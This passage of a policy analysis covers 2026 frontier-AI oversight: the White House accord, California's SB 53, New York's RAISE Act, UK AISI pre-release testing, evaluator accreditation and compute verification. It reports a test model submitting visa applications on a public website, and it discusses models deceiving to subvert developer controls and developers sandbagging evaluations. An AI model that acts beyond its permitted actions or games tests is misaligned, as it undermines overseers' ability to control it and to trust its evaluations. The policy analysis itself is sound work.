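The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general) has even less legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board. Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. A regulator could check whether each company has hired an outside evaluator, but little else in the document is definite enough to check.

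A task force called the Super Intelligence Force is supposed to make the accord firmer. It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force is commissioning a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and that it discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

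The task force first demanded incident reports. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public website. The next day the task force said that companies had to disclose and fix such incidents as a matter of national security. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement.

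By mid-November the approach may have softened. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a weak source because it is a software company's news post, reports that the task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months if they reported serious incidents. The argument for this is sensible, since a company that expects punishment has a reason not to look for problems. But limiting liability does nothing to expose companies that don't report.

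### California and New York

The states have gone further than the federal government in making developers' promises legally binding. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in it. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which addresses part of the European gap.

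SB 53 does not require anyone to let outsiders test a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a European maximum of at least 3%. Employees who report a serious danger have legal protection, which may matter more than the fine because they can see whether the company follows its framework and the state mostly can't.

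Enforcing a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to keep them vague. A promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run a specific test by a specific date. The law requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, such as how the company sets thresholds and whether it uses outside assessors, but leaves most of the content to the company.

SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model used it to subvert the developer's controls, it happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether a company had to report a similar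 incident could depend on how lawyers interpret the deception clause.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, resembles California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A federal executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and either state's rules could end up narrower than written.

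### Who tests first

AISI, which the British government founded in 2023, has no legal right to test anyone's model, but leading developers have let it test theirs before release since then. Much of the best public evidence on cyber-offence comes from those tests. In September 2026 this voluntary testing met an obstacle that neither AISI nor the developers had created.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model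 "because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying that only a set of American organisations had access to it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts this as the first of two times Anthropic declined to submit a model that month. The other models at issue, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all came out on 22 September, two days before the request became public.

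Even if Washington's policy meant only a short wait, that wait can have the same effect as a ban when releases come quickly. If American agencies use their full 30 days and the developer releases the model on day 31, AISI can test it only after its release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, for the reversal. A month later AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

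Voluntary access failed and recovered within a few weeks. The recovery is some evidence that the arrangement is more reliable than its legal basis suggests, since both governments and the companies evidently found it worth keeping. But AISI lost access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and it needed a political favour to regain the rest of its access. A regulator whose access depends on relations between two governments should expect to lose it when those relations are worst, which may also be when it most needs to know what a model can do.

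A British law requiring testing might have helped less than it seems. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the EU can withdraw a model from its market. But it could not easily force an American company to hand over an unreleased model against the US government's wishes, and the company might respond by not releasing the model in Britain. Companies that cooperate voluntarily also give testers help that is hard to compel, such as versions without safeguards and engineers who explain how to run them. The stronger argument for a British law is that it would give AISI bargaining power.

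Narayan has planned changes to a cybersecurity bill that would tighten the duty on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the American task force has discussed something similar, although the law behind existing information-sharing was due to expire in December. Both plans would collect reports from victims, giving governments information about incidents from a source that no developer controls. However, victims often can't tell which model carried out the attack or whether a person ordered it.

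### Checking the NSA's work

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, accepts the basic design of Executive Order 14409 but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that no qualified outsider could catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while the government keeps the final decision. These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies concerned, and they don't rely on money from AI developers.

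She also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to powerful models. The order does not include any. Published criteria would let a hospital or power company understand why it was rejected, and would make favouritism easier to spot.

The proposal would probably catch some technical errors. It would be a weaker check on the government, because several of these centres are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Even a centre that is independent of the developers could therefore depend on the agency whose work it reviews. The extra step would also use up part of a window of at most 30 days. The results would stay classified, so the public would have to trust a second institution in addition to the one it trusts now.

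Secrecy has one advantage here, because a benchmark is harder to game if the developer has never seen it. Any rule that imposes burdens based on a test score gives developers a reason to pass the test, whether or not they reduce the danger it was meant to measure. A company could train a model to do badly on known questions, or submit an early checkpoint. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but each detailed result they share would make the next model's score slightly less trustworthy.

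### Private evaluators with a licence

Another proposal is for the government, or a body it recognises, to accredit private firms to do the testing. Developers would need a favourable report from an accredited firm. This could bring in more expertise than a government can hire, and firms could specialise in different risks. An industry body that writes its own safety and security standards could run the scheme. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chairman may permit such a body.

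The main danger with private evaluators is that developers choose and pay them. Strict evaluators then lose business to lenient ones, and accreditation only sets a minimum standard, so a developer can still choose a firm that barely meets it. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on developers. This would give private evaluators much of the independence of a regulator, though it would also bring in much of the bureaucracy.

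It's also unclear who would qualify. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Others replied that the field is small and that former employees of those companies are often the best qualified. Contractors with fewer ties may know less about severe risks. Booz Allen's head of AI told Axios that many current evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model creates vulnerabilities in the software it writes. Elon Musk suggested that companies review each other's models, which would address the shortage of expertise but require rivals to share secrets.

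An industry body would also need a way to enforce its standards. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, is a private organisation, but it works under a federal regulator and can expel a firm from the business. An AI body without comparable backing might be unable to make its members follow the standards it publishes.

### Verifying computing use

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, looks for checks that depend less on judgement. Several of the 23 recommendations in its report on automated AI research concern verification technology, meaning hardware and software that let one party confirm facts about another's computing without seeing everything. CAISI and industry would lead a consortium to develop it. The plan includes shared hardware for experiments, prize competitions and one data centre built so that outsiders could fully verify its use. Intelligence agencies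 would also develop ways to monitor computing without the owner's cooperation, which matters for foreign developers.

Some of the arithmetic behind such checks is simple. If N chips each perform at most r operations a second, and training uses a fraction u of that, then over t seconds the total is

C = N × r × u × t

An inspector who has counted a site's chips can reject physically impossible claims about training, and can be fairly sure that a small site did not train a frontier model by itself. For example, 10,000 chips that each have a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that peak, would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. They would need about 290 days to reach California's level of 10²⁶.

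An inspector can't tell what a large site did from an estimate of its total computing. Chips that could train a new model in a month could instead be used that month to answer customers or run thousands of agents that do research. To distinguish these uses, an inspector needs records of the work itself, which companies regard as among their most valuable secrets. A company could also divide a training run among several sites. The amount of computing also doesn't measure danger very well, since better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount.

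Verification is still probably the most promising proposal for limiting automated research, because an agreed limit on computing for an activity is at least a quantity. IFP proposes defining in advance which research activities are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing towards safety work or wider use of existing models. Checking that move would require a breakdown of computing by purpose, the same kind of information METR had planned to examine at Anthropic before the company dropped the check.

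But IFP is asking for prototypes, testbeds and research programmes, which suggests that a regulator can't yet buy the equipment. It finds that automation is increasing while the resulting speedup and its risks remain poorly understood, and it chooses measures that would be useful even if the risks turned out to be low.

All of these schemes need people. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, only a little more than METR had raised in commitments in six months. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American infrastructure operators defend themselves, is absent from the task force's work. More access would also create more places from which secrets could leak. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, warned that AI companies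 couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A regulator that kept its own copies would need better security than the companies have, with a smaller budget.

### What bank supervisors have

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their daily work, since both read internal records, talk to staff and learn how the institution behaves when nothing has gone wrong, but their legal positions are quite different.

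Federal law requires regular examinations of American banks and gives examiners access to the banks' records. Lying to examiners or obstructing an examination is a crime. If examiners find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it, impose fines or remove the managers responsible. Senior examiners who leave have to wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. METR's staff at Anthropic, by contrast, have a contract and the right to publish. If Anthropic declines a request or ends the arrangement, they can tell the public, but they can't force Anthropic to comply or continue.

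Bank examination reports are confidential, so a bank's customers don't learn what its supervisors think of it. METR, an invited evaluator, can state its main conclusions publicly even when Anthropic removes the evidence. An AI regulator modelled closely on bank supervision might therefore see more than METR does but tell the public less.

Having legal powers doesn't guarantee that regulators will use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

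The deeper difference is that bank examiners can calculate a bank's capital ratio and compare it with the required one, even if people disagree about what the requirement should be. There is no such figure for a model's tendency to undermine its operators. A supervisor could compel an AI company to produce every transcript it has, and would then face the same judgement calls as METR. The lack of a measure is a reason to start supervisors with duties that have definite answers and add harder ones as measurements improve, but it is not a good reason to deny everyone the right to see the records until measurements are perfect.

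### Duties and the evidence for them

A legal duty is useful only to the extent that evidence would reveal a breach. The answers below apply to December 2026 and optimistically assume that the regulator has enough qualified staff.

| Duty | Evidence a regulator would need | Can it obtain that evidence today? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The document | Yes, in California. The EU receives signatories' frameworks; New York's duty starts in January 2027 |
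| Report serious incidents | The company's report, plus logs or victims' reports to reveal what it left out | Reports, yes, in the EU and California. Unreported incidents, only by luck, a whistleblower or an investigation |
| Follow the published framework | Records of tests, release decisions and safeguards | The EU can demand records. California depends largely on whistleblowers and legal action. There is no general federal power |
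| Let outsiders evaluate a model | The evaluators' terms of access and their full report | Yes, in the EU, for companies that sign the Code. Elsewhere, mostly what the company or evaluator publishes |
| Keep cyber ability below a threshold | The model without safeguards, and tests hard enough to bound its ability | The EU can demand a model on its market; the US and UK need consent. Tests can reveal a breach more easily than compliance |
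| Block help with biological weapons | The public model, plus records of everywhere the filters run | Partly. Testers can find failures in public, but gaps in internal coverage usually come from company records |
| Keep internal agents under control | Complete logs, proof of what the monitors cover, and evidence of how the models behave when unobserved | No, not fully. Logs can reveal violations, but no regulator can yet establish that there were none |
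| Stay below a set pace of automated research | Scores of unreleased models, computing by purpose, staff time and an agreed baseline | Not routinely. METR saw much of this at Anthropic by invitation, and the answer was still uncertain |
| Keep a training run below a computing limit | Chip counts, power use and records of the work | Roughly, from company records. Independent verification of what the chips did is still at the research stage |
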